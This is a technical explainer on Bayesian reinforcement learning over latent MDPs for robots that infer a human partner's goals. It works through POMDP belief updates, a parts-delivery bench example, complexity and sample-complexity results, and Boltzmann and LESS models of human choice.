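# Bayesian reinforcement learning over latent MDPs for robots that work alongside people

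## A robot that must guess what a person wants

Bayesian reinforcement learning is a way to choose actions in a task whose rules or aims are partly unknown. A robot that uses it assigns a probability to each version of the task it might be facing, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks actions that do well on average across the versions. When the robot works next to a person, the unknown is often something about the person, such as which part they need next, where they are walking, or how close they like a machine to come. Sensors can't record what the person wants, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does. One approach treats each possibility as a separate decision problem and assumes that the robot faces one of these problems without knowing which. Researchers call the set a latent MDP. "Latent" means hidden, and MDP stands for Markov decision process,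 the standard mathematical description of a task that unfolds in steps.

### A task as a decision process

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a robot arm with a repetitive pick-and-place job. The arm's state is the latest angles and speeds of its joints, and its action is a voltage for each motor. After each action the world moves to a new state, and this change is called a transition. Motors and grippers are imperfect, so the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. An MDP therefore gives a probability for every outcome, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

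Each step also yields a reward, which is a single number. For the arm, Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for every object it picks up and places, and a small deduction at each step for jerky motion. One run of the task is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Suppose the arm places three objects in 20 steps and loses 0.02 per step to jerkiness. Its return is 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. In tasks that never end, this sum could grow without limit, so designers often discount each reward by multiplying it by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. Discounting is not necessary for a short task with a definite end.

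A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each action if the rule involves chance. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected return, which is the probability-weighted average of the return over all possible outcomes. The actions can be as low-level as voltages or as high-level as "fetch the bracket", in which case other software works out how to move the joints.

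A state is Markov if it contains everything about the past that affects the future. For a robot arm working alone, joint readings and object positions come close enough. If a person across the table wants only one of the objects, the robot earns the +1 only for delivering that one. Which object the person wants therefore belongs in the state, but the robot can't observe it directly.

### Reasoning about what the sensors cannot read

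What the robot can do is collect evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for that. It starts from a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and produces a posterior, the probability after it:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The denominator is the overall probability of the evidence, and dividing by it makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

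*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the rule with a small puzzle. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Before the agent listens, the prior is 0.5 for each door, so opening either one is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, the posterior for "left" is 0.85 × 0.5 divided by (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5), or 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is still worth only 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. This posterior becomes the prior for a second listen. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the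 probability rises to about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7.

Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best long-run policy for an agent that meets these doors repeatedly, with the tiger placed at random after each opening. The policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five. The right amount of evidence depends on the stakes and on the quality of the evidence, and a planner can calculate it from these without anyone choosing a confidence threshold by hand.

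The tiger puzzle is a small example of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The definition adds two items to the ordinary MDP. One is a set of possible observations. The other is a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. In place of the state, the agent works with a belief b, a probability for every state the world might be in. After action a and observation o it computes a new belief:

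b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum applies the transition model to the old belief to predict the current state. The factor in front weights each possible state by the probability of the observation in that state. This procedure, called a Bayes filter, applies Bayes' rule once per step and accounts for changes in the state between steps.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate a hidden state that changes with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. A robot starts in one of the other three, each equally likely, and those three look identical. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If it does not see the goal afterward, its belief shifts from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. After another try to the east and still no goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.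 The robot has seen only identical squares, but not seeing the goal is evidence about where it is.

The agent needs no memory beyond its belief, because a correctly computed belief already contains everything that past actions and observations reveal about the present state. Storing only the single best guess would lose information the agent needs, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.97 for the same door produce the same guess but call for different behaviour.

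Every action in a POMDP both changes the world and reveals something about it, and the planner judges both effects by how they change expected return. POMDPs therefore have no separate category for actions that gather information. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, a survey (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022), gives the example of a driverless car at a junction without signals. Slowing down loses a few seconds, but it lets the car learn what the pedestrians and other drivers intend, so it may get across sooner than if it had pressed on.

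### One attempt, within reach of a person

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error, often over many thousands of attempts. In the textbook exercise of balancing a pole on a cart, each new episode starts with the pole upright again, unaffected by the last fall. This kind of repetition is difficult for robots even when no people are nearby. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, lists slow interactions, costly resets, worn equipment and safety risks, and concludes that large-scale random exploration in the physical world is generally impractical.

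Learning by practice is much harder for a robot when a person is nearby, because practice with people is expensive, can hurt them, and is often subject to ethical limits. For these reasons, *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), a paper on models of human behaviour for training robots, calls large-scale data collection with real people infeasible. Robots usually practise with simulated people instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of real-world successes, describes this approach as appealing where human actions are fairly easy to model, but warns that people often act with limited rationality and in ways that depend on more than the current state.

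A robot can learn in simulation how people tend to reach for things, but it can only find out during the job which part a particular person wants that morning. The job happens once, and even a second attempt with the same person would not be a fresh start, because the person would remember the first and might want something else by then.

Some mistakes also cannot be undone. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Live Once*, studied robots that get a single trial with no resets, such as a disaster-relief robot fetching an object from a damaged building. Like the present formulation, theirs allows only one life, but it assumes that the robot can recover from any mistake and carry on. That assumption is reasonable for a robot stuck behind debris but not for an arm that has just struck somebody's hand, where a method that relies on recovery has little to offer.

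So the robot has one attempt, some of its errors are permanent, and any practice with this person has consequences. In *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization*, Lee, Hou and colleagues (2020) framed this problem for robots as Bayesian reinforcement learning over latent MDPs, with penalties that count from the first step.

*Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (Saborío, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop robot that helps a worker assemble one of two types of insect hotel, a small wooden shelter for insects. The types share four parts, and each has two of its own. The robot is not told which type the worker is building. It watches through overhead cameras and fetches missing parts, planning with a POMDP that gives a penalty of 0.5 for each look, a penalty of 10 for fetching a part without enough information, and a reward of 2 for a well-founded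 delivery. With these values, the robot tended to bring the shared parts first and hold back the type-specific ones until it had seen enough.

The system runs on a physical robot, but the measured results come from simulation. In 20 runs of one scenario, the worker finished the hotel every time, taking 344 seconds on average and spending 227 of them waiting for parts. Some of that delay came from slow planning and cautious driving, and the figures describe an early prototype, but they do show that caution slows the person as well as the robot. When all the type-specific parts were missing, the worker's progress could not reveal the type, so the robot brought one part, watched whether the worker used it, and if not, brought the other kind. This trial and error was harmless because a wrong delivery only left a spare piece of wood on the table.

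### The bench

A wrong guess can do harm when a robot brings parts to a person at a bench. The person is about to need either part A or part B, which are equally likely, and the robot starts with no other information. It can bring A, bring B, stand aside, or watch for one more step. To deliver a part, its arm has to cross the space in front of the person. If the arm brings the right part, the person is expecting it and takes the part, but if it brings the wrong one, it cuts across the person's path as they reach the other way.

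| Robot's action | Person needs A | Person needs B | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring A | +10 | −20 | Task ends |
| Bring B | −20 | +10 | Task ends |
| Stand aside | 0 | 0 | Task ends |
| Watch one step | −1 | −1 | Robot chooses again |

Watching helps the robot because the person's hand movements are evidence of which part they want. At each step the robot watches, the hand moves toward the wanted part with probability 0.8 and toward the other part with probability 0.2. It may move toward the other part because a tool lies on that side or because the person is shifting in their seat. Each movement depends only on which part the person wants, not on earlier movements, and the person does not change their mind. The return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

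This is a POMDP whose only hidden state is which part the person wants, A or B. A hidden fact like this about the person or the task is called a latent variable, written θ. The robot's belief b(θ) starts at 0.5 for each part. The task resembles the tiger problem, except that the robot can choose not to act, and nothing resets afterwards.

The designer chooses these numbers. The −20 penalty makes the planner less likely to choose a collision course, but it does not physically stop the arm. *Physical AI* likewise argues that safety penalties in general cannot replace separate safeguards such as collision detection and emergency stops.

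The bench problem is small enough to solve with pencil and paper, and it raises the same questions as a real workshop. How should the robot turn hand movements into probabilities for A and B? Given those probabilities, when should it fetch a part, keep watching, or leave the person alone? What happens when the probabilities are wrong, for instance because the person wants neither part?

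## The latent MDP: a fixed but hidden version of the task

The only thing hidden from the robot at the bench is θ, which stays fixed during the job. A latent MDP generalises this to M MDPs that share their states and actions but differ in their transition probabilities or rewards.

Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, gave a formal definition. With θ as the label that tells the MDPs apart, a latent MDP has:

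- S states and A actions, the same for every θ
- for each θ, transition probabilities T_θ(s, a, s′), reward probabilities R_θ(s, a, r) and starting-state probabilities ν_θ(s)
- a mixing weight w(θ) for each θ, with all the weights adding up to 1
- a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode

Each episode starts with a random draw that selects θ with probability w(θ). The robot then acts for H steps in that MDP. It sees states and rewards but never θ, and it needs a policy π that maximises

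Σ_θ w(θ) × E_θ^π[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

where E_θ^π is the expected value when θ is in force and the robot follows π. One policy has to serve all M problems, so it must draw on the history as well as the current state. In Kwon and colleagues' setting, where rewards are 0 or 1, the best policy that ignores history is only sure to earn 1/M of the best possible return.

In learning theory, the weights are the frequencies with which each θ occurs, because θ is drawn again at the start of each of many episodes. For a robot that gets only one episode, they are its prior, the designer's estimate of how likely each θ is.

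The bench has two MDPs, each with weight 0.5, and its state records the latest hand movement. Because θ sets the probability of each movement, the person's behavior is part of the transition function. The human model is the part of that function that gives the probability of each human action for each θ.

When the robot knows all these quantities, it can update its belief recursively:

b₁(θ) = w(θ) ν_θ(s₁) / Σ_θ′ w(θ′) ν_θ′(s₁)

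b_{t+1}(θ) = b_t(θ) T_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) R_θ(s_t, a_t, r_t) / Σ_θ′ b_t(θ′) T_θ′(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) R_θ′(s_t, a_t, r_t)

This is the Bayes filter without its prediction step, because θ does not change between observations. If the robot cannot observe the reward, as when the reward is a person's satisfaction, the R factors drop out. In the bench example they cancel even if the reward is observed, because watching gives a reward of −1 for either θ. One hand movement toward A raises b(A) from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. Because the update multiplies the existing probabilities, a value of θ that starts with probability zero stays at zero. The values that start above zero make up the robot's hypothesis space.

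### Relatives of the latent MDP

The same idea has gone by many names, including multi-model MDP, concurrent MDP and contextual MDP. Some neighbouring models differ in substance.

| Model | What is hidden | Can it change during the task? |
|---|---|---|
| POMDP | Any part of the state | Yes |
| Mixed-observability MDP | One component of the state, while the rest is visible | Yes, and the robot's actions may change it |
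| Latent MDP | Which of M MDPs is in force | No |
| Hidden-parameter MDP | A list of numbers that sets the dynamics | Not in the original version |
| Bayes-adaptive MDP | Which MDP is in force, out of any set the prior covers | No |

Every latent MDP is also a POMDP. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) describes the conversion, which pairs each state s with a θ, allows moves only between pairs with the same θ, and lets the robot observe only s. In a latent MDP, the hidden part, θ, never changes. In the repeated tiger problem, by contrast, the tiger moves after the agent opens a door, so the agent's belief returns to 0.5. Bordais and Raskin point out that uncertainty about a fixed θ, measured by entropy, cannot grow on average. For two hypotheses, entropy runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (even odds). At the bench, a belief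 of 0.8 has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The next hand movement raises the belief to 0.94 with probability 0.68 and lowers it to 0.5 with probability 0.32. The robot may end up less sure, but the average entropy falls to 0.54 bits.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP puts the belief into the state. "The hand last moved toward A, and b(A) = 0.94" is then a state that the robot can fully observe. Any latent MDP with known models can be rewritten this way. The prior can also cover far larger sets of models, such as every possible transition table.

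*MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) treats the latent MDP as a restricted mixed-observability MDP. Its example is the management of the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird, for which four experts each supplied a model of how the population might respond to protective measures. The restriction assumes that the true model is one of those supplied, is unaffected by actions, never changes, and cannot be observed directly, but people can violate several of these assumptions.

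### People who do not fit the definition

Suppose the hand moves toward A five times in a row, and then the person switches to B and the hand moves toward B from then on. A robot that treats θ as fixed has b(A) = 0.999 after the first five movements, and it takes five movements toward B to return to even odds. If its model allows a 5% chance of a change of mind at each step, b(A) reaches only 0.98, and two movements toward B lower it to 0.43. A mixed-observability MDP can represent such changes. The version of the hidden-parameter MDP in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) can too, because it gives the hidden parameter its own transition probabilities.

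A designer can also keep θ fixed by making it a whole schedule, such as "A for four steps, then B". Over ten steps, there are 20 possible schedules if the person switches between A and B at most once, and 1,024 if they may switch any number of times.

Other hidden facts vary continuously. A person may like the gripper to stop anywhere from 35 to 50 cm away, so no finite list of MDPs can cover every possible preference exactly. Hidden-parameter MDPs handle this with a continuous θ. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) introduced the original version, in which θ changes only the dynamics and every instance shares one reward function. That suits an unknown reaching speed but not an unknown preference. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (2020) lets θ affect the reward as well, and can use separate latent variables for dynamics and reward. A cruder option is to divide the range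 into a grid. Distances from 20 to 80 cm in steps of 5 cm give 13 MDPs, and adding a second preference with 13 values raises the count to 169.

Trust is harder to model because it depends on what the robot does. If a dropped part makes the person warier, the robot's action has changed the hidden variable, which breaks two of Chadès and colleagues' assumptions. A mixed-observability MDP allows for this change. Sometimes a designer can keep the latent MDP by moving the changing part into the visible state. For example, the visible state can count failed handovers, while θ represents a fixed trait, such as how sharply this person reacts to a failure.

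### Planning when the models are known

Latent MDPs are hard to plan in and hard to learn. If the designer knows every T_θ, R_θ and w(θ), the robot only has to plan, which requires computation. If these are unknown, the robot must also learn them by acting, which requires episodes, and episodes are much harder to obtain than computation when a person is at the bench.

Chadès and colleagues proved that exact planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. Researchers generally expect the hardest of these to need exponential time. The proof starts from a game already known to be PSPACE-hard, in which a player must find out which of n possible worlds is real by asking a limited number of questions, whose answers are partly random. Chadès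 and colleagues turned each world into a θ, each question into an action and each answer into a visible state. A final action names a world and earns a reward if correct. Any method that solves every latent MDP would therefore solve every such game.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. With three questions, two possible answers and five rounds, a plan must specify a question for each of 31 histories, and there are about 600 trillion such plans. Good algorithms avoid listing every plan, but the number of histories still doubles every round.

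Even so, the structure helps in practice. On a finch problem with 81 visible states and two models, an exact solver that planned four steps ahead took 704 seconds when it treated the problem as a general POMDP, but only 0.6 seconds when it used the split between visible and hidden parts.

A designer who doesn't trust any set of weights may prefer the policy with the best return under the worst θ. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that this version is PSPACE-complete too, even when part of the ordinary state is also hidden. The best policy may now need to choose actions at random. In one of their examples, one action earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and the other action does the reverse. Always choosing the same action could earn 0, but choosing by coin flip earns 0.5 on average in either environment.

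*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows which restrictions make this worst-case problem easier. If all transitions and observations are deterministic, the problem becomes NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but may take very long to find one. If the environments have the same random dynamics and differ only in which label each state displays, the problem remains PSPACE-complete. People's movements are noisy, so the deterministic result is little help for a robot working with someone at the bench.

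### The lock that makes learning expensive

Suppose the robot does not know the models and must learn a good policy over many episodes, each with a new hidden θ. Kwon and colleagues proved in 2021 that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with M. They proved this by constructing a latent MDP that works like a combination lock.

The smallest interesting version has three MDPs and three steps, and at each step one of the A actions is correct. Depending on the MDP, a wrong action can lead to a dead end, where the robot stays without reward until the episode ends.

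| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | Only the right action continues | Only the right action continues | The right action earns 1 |
| θ = 2 | Every action continues | Every action except the right one continues | No reward |
| θ = 3 | Every action except the right one continues | Only the right action continues | No reward |

If the robot knew that θ = 1, it could solve the lock one dial at a time, since a wrong action leads straight to the dead end. With four actions, it would need at most 12 attempts. The other two MDPs cancel out this feedback. At step 1, the right action fails if θ = 3 and a wrong action fails if θ = 1, so every action leads to the dead end in one episode out of three. At step 2, every action leads there in half of the remaining episodes, so no partial sequence looks better than any other. Only the complete right sequence produces a reward, and only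 when θ = 1, which is a third of episodes. The robot therefore has to search through 4³ = 64 sequences and try each one several times.

With M MDPs, the search covers A^M action sequences. Kwon and colleagues then replaced each step with a small tree of states, which gives the robot about SA/M choices where it previously had A. They also replaced the reward with a coin toss that comes up heads with probability ½ + ε after the right sequence and ½ otherwise. Telling these two cases apart takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, so finding a policy within ε of the best takes at least on the order of (SA/M)^M / ε² episodes.

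The paper summarises the bound more loosely as (SA)^M. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 latent MDPs, that gives 40⁵, or about 100 million episodes. The full theorem gives 8⁵/ε², or about 3.3 million episodes when ε = 0.1. Both figures leave out constant factors. At one episode a minute, running continuously, 3.3 million episodes would take about six years and 100 million would take about 195.

These are worst-case figures, and few real tasks are built so that their feedback cancels out. Still, all the transitions in the lock are deterministic and each MDP is easy to solve alone, so the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing θ.

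Learning is not much easier when the MDPs differ only in their rewards, as they might when the unknown is a preference. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, found a lower bound for this case that still grows as SA raised to a power proportional to √M.

### When the versions look different

The lock is hard to learn because the robot cannot tell the MDPs apart until it has solved the puzzle. Kwon and colleagues showed in 2021 that learning becomes tractable when the robot can tell them apart sooner. They call a latent MDP δ-strongly separated if, for every state and action, any two of its MDPs differ by at least δ in the probabilities of what happens next. Each step then gives the robot some evidence about θ. After enough steps, it can sort its past episodes by θ and learn each MDP almost as if someone had labelled the episodes.

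Their method needed long episodes and a good first estimate of the models. In one experiment with seven states, two actions and three MDPs, they used a million four-step episodes to prepare that estimate and 5,000 longer ones to complete it. The method failed when the separation fell below 0.2.

Chen and colleagues removed the need for a first estimate and found almost exactly how long the episodes must be. Measuring δ as total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), they showed that learning from a polynomial number of samples requires a horizon of at least about log(M/ε)/δ², and that a slightly longer horizon is enough. This threshold is roughly the time needed to identify θ with error probability ε. When episodes are much shorter, the number of samples required is again exponential.

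In the bench example, watching the hand separates A from B by δ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Chen and colleagues' general bound guarantees that 21 hand movements identify the part with at most a 5% chance of error, though a direct calculation shows that a majority vote over seven movements is enough. If the hand moved toward the wanted part only 55% of the time, δ would be 0.1 and the general bound would rise to 738 movements, because it grows with 1/δ².

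Strong separation is a demanding condition. The bench example does not meet it because standing aside ends the task with the same result for A and B. Chen and colleagues therefore also studied separation under particular policies, which suits a robot that watches before it acts.

Weak separation is sometimes harmless. In an experiment with a hidden wind, *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) found little benefit from modelling the wind when it barely changed the transitions. This reasoning holds only when θ affects the dynamics and not the reward. Two people may move almost identically but want different parts, and the robot still receives a penalty of 20 for bringing the wrong one.

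Separation helps much less with planning. Chen and colleagues showed that even approximating the best achievable return is NP-hard when the models are known and strongly separated. Their planner's running time grows as SA raised to the power 2 ln(M/ε)/δ². With five MDPs (M = 5), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the exponent is about 31.

### Labels, hints and a general algorithm

Revealing θ after each episode also avoids the lock problem. Kwon and colleagues proved in 2021 that with these labels, learning takes only polynomially many episodes, even without any separation between the MDPs. In a workshop, the robot can often get the label by observing whether the person takes the part or hands it back, or by asking them afterwards.

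A hint at the start also helps. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot that receives a weak clue about θ before each episode, such as a glance at the day's order sheet. The clue removes the exponential dependence on M, but regret, the total return lost over K episodes compared with the best policy, then grows as K^(2/3) instead of the usual √K. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The √K rate is possible only if the robot competes with policies that ignore the clue, or accepts the exponential dependence on M again.

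The 2021 paper left open whether any algorithm could learn every latent MDP from a number of episodes that is exponential in M but not in the length of the episode. Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024) presented such an algorithm in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*. It keeps a set of candidate models that fit the data so far, looks for a policy on which two candidates make different predictions, and runs combinations of such policies to rule candidates out. The guarantee does not depend on separation, labels or hints.

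"Tractable" here means that, for a fixed, small M, the number of episodes needed is polynomial in everything else. The guarantee includes the factor S⁶A⁴ raised to the power 2M − 1. For 10 states, 4 actions and 5 MDPs, that factor alone exceeds 10⁷⁵. The 2024 result establishes how the required number of episodes grows, but nobody could run that many with people.

### When the designer supplies the models

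A robot at a bench usually starts with models that its designer wrote down or fitted to data, so it doesn't have to learn how a person who wants A behaves. It only has to infer whether this person wants A, which the belief update does within a single episode. The lower bound on learning therefore does not apply to it.

Planning remains hard in the worst case, but that case requires many hypotheses or a long horizon. With two hypotheses, the belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and a computer can check a fine grid of values. Each further hypothesis adds a dimension to that grid, so adding MDPs as a precaution increases the computation needed.

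Even with good models, the robot may identify the person's target too late. If the hand reaches the part after four movements, a robot that needs to see seven to be 95% sure will be late, however accurate its probabilities are. In this case, improving δ helps more than improving the planner. For example, the designer can place the two parts further apart so that reaches toward them look different sooner.

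The designer still has to obtain the models. Recording people at work without knowing their goals brings back the learning problem, including all its worst cases. Asking volunteers to fetch a particular part avoids this, because the designer then knows the θ for every recording. However, these recordings cover only the goals the designer thought to assign, while the belief update and every planning result above assume that the true θ is among the candidates.

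## Turning a person's movements into beliefs about intent

The belief updates so far all assume a 0.8 probability that the hand moves toward the part the person wants. Such probabilities come from the human model. The Bayes filter changes the belief only by comparing how well each value of θ predicted what the person did, so a poor human model produces poor beliefs however good the sensors are.

### What θ can stand for and what counts as evidence

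At the bench, θ is a goal. Designers have also used it for preferences, plans and lasting traits.

| What θ stands for | Example | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which part the person wants next | Reaching, walking, gaze, joystick commands |
| Feature weights | How much the person minds a mug passing over a laptop | Demonstrations, pushes on the arm, speech |
| Order of steps | Which pair of parts the person will join next | Body position, parts already used |
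| Working speed | How soon the person tires | Time per step, pauses |
| Type of partner | A beginner who refuses help | Failed attempts, gestures to stop |

A feature is a measurable property of a motion, such as how close the mug passes to the laptop, and its weight sets how much it adds to or subtracts from the reward. A set of weights ranks every path the arm could take, whereas a goal specifies only one outcome.

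Robots often combine several kinds of evidence. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025), an assembly robot uses body tracking and force measurements to infer which parts the person will join next and whether they want to guide the arm by hand. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) combines an operator's gaze with the motion of the arm they are steering. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) uses a person's distance from each task and the direction they are heading, and adds spoken questions.

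Some evidence arrives too late to be of much use. The insect-hotel robot of Saborío and colleagues detects coloured parts, not hand movements, so it learns of an action only after the worker has finished it. The researchers tested the effect of poor sensing by simulating smaller hotels, 100 times for each level of sensor accuracy. The robot finished them consistently even when its observations were nearly random. However, completion is a poor measure of inference, because a robot can complete any hotel by bringing every part. The return is a better measure because it includes the penalties for uninformed deliveries, and it rose as the sensors improved.

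### The Boltzmann model

A common human model assumes that people mostly choose good actions for their goal, and that the worse a mistake is, the less often they make it. This is the Boltzmann, or noisily rational, model:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_θ(s, a′))

Q_θ(s, a) is the value of action a in state s to a person whose hidden fact is θ. The exponential turns differences in value into ratios of probability, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The designer has to choose Q. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), where a person and software steer a robot arm together, Q is the progress an action makes toward the goal minus the effort it takes. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), where the person walks between tasks, Q depends on the remaining distance.

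The constant β sets how closely people follow Q. If a hand movement toward the wanted part has a Q-value of 1 and a movement the other way has a Q-value of 0, the probability of moving toward the wanted part is exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1). This probability is 0.5 at β = 0, so the movements carry no information about which part the person wants. It is 0.8 at β = 1.39, the figure for the bench, and 0.95 at β = 3. It approaches 1 as β grows without limit.

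Values of β from different systems are not comparable, because β multiplies Q. Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres makes Q a hundred times larger, so β must be a hundred times smaller to give the same predictions. Here the designer sets β to a constant, either by judgement or by fitting it to recordings, though some robots estimate it during the task to check the model.

The formula comes from mathematical psychology and economics. Luce's axiom of choice implies that the probability of picking an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. If desirability grows exponentially with reward, this rule gives the Boltzmann model.

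*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same formula differently. Suppose a person settles for an average reward a little below the best possible. Many patterns of choice give the same average. If three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 and the person averages 0.8, they might take the best action 80% of the time and the worst 20%, or the best 60% and the middle one 40%. The derivation uses the pattern with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond the average. In this example, the probabilities are 68%, 24% and 8%, which is the Boltzmann model with β = 2.1.

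Neither derivation shows that people's errors are random. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, such as one in which people misjudge the value of each option and then pick the one that seems best. Errors can also follow a pattern. For example, a worker might always reach around the spot where a lamp used to stand. The Boltzmann model treats each detour as an independent error, so each one counts as new evidence about the goal. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers an alternative that allows for consistent errors and lets a robot adapt to them within a short episode. It also warns that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, a robot cannot use it to infer the right reward from their behavior.

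In the model, every movement is also an attempt to reach the goal and never a message to the robot, which becomes a problem when people try to correct the robot.

### Three movements at the bench

A person moves toward A with probability 0.8 if they want A and 0.2 if they want B. Each movement toward A therefore multiplies the robot's odds that they want A by four, and each movement toward B divides those odds by four.

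| Movements seen | Odds of A to B | b(A) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| A | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |
| A, A | 16 to 1 | 0.941 |
| A, A, A | 64 to 1 | 0.985 |
| A, A, A, B | 16 to 1 | 0.941 |

The opposing movement cancels exactly one agreeing movement. With even starting odds and the Q values above, the whole table reduces to one line, in which n_A and n_B count the movements each way:

log(b(A) / b(B)) = β (n_A − n_B)

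A wrong β therefore makes the robot too sure or too hesitant. If the robot assumes β = 3 for a person who really moves with β = 1.39, its belief in A after two movements toward A is 0.998. That belief implies an error in about one in 400 such cases, but the actual error rate is one in 17.

The update also assumes that each movement is separate evidence. A camera may record ten frames of one reach, all showing the hand going the same way. If the robot treats every frame as a new movement, that single reach moves the odds from even to about a million to one. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people steer a robot arm with a joystick. It averages the commands over one second and caps the belief in any goal at 0.95. At the bench, such a cap would let three opposing movements overturn any amount of earlier evidence. *End-to-end Optimization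 of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) smooths the probabilities over time and then recalibrates them on separate data, so that goals given a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Both methods depart from Bayes' rule to compensate for a human model in which repeated evidence counts as new.

### Goals that share their first steps

If a person would do the same thing for either goal, watching them do it doesn't help identify the goal. Suppose goals A and B both require a screwdriver. Reaching for it is equally likely under both, so the odds stay at 1 to 1, and more computation won't change them. The four parts shared by the insect hotels are equally uninformative, as is chopping vegetables when the dish could be a salad or a stew.

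Objects that are close together cause a milder version of this problem because the paths to them overlap for most of the way. Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compute how distinguishable two goals are under the Boltzmann model in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*. With equal priors, the log odds of the true goal over another equal β times the extra cost the observed path would have if the person were heading for the other goal. When two tea bags lie side by side, that extra cost is close to zero until the gripper has almost reached them. The researchers therefore searched for layouts that keep the log odds positive even when the person's joystick commands are noisy.

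In the paper's simulations, software steered an arm toward one of several objects while the robot inferred which. With five objects, the robot's final guess was right 88% of the time in random layouts and 100% in the best layout found. With eight objects, the size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports a rise from 25% to 54% in a table but from 67% to 97% in the text. In one scene with three objects, the robot took longer to commit to an answer in the better layout (9.4 seconds) than in the random ones (6.9 seconds on average).

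A recipe can't be rearranged in this way. If recipes share steps, the robot can help with those steps, wait for one that differs, ask the person, or act in a way that prompts a choice that reveals the person's intent.

### Several good ways to do the same thing

The Boltzmann model spreads probability over the available options, so its predictions depend on how the designer lists them. Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both paths are equally good. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the designer adds two more paths on the right that barely differ from the existing one, the probability of going left falls to 0.25, although nothing about the person has changed.

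Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, checked this prediction in an online study. Of the participants who saw one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A second group of 37 people saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23%. LESS, the alternative that the researchers proposed, predicted 47.5%. It divides the weight of each path by the density of similar paths around it:

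P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / density of similar paths

The data rule out the Boltzmann prediction. They are consistent with LESS, but a group of 37 is too small to show that LESS is accurate.

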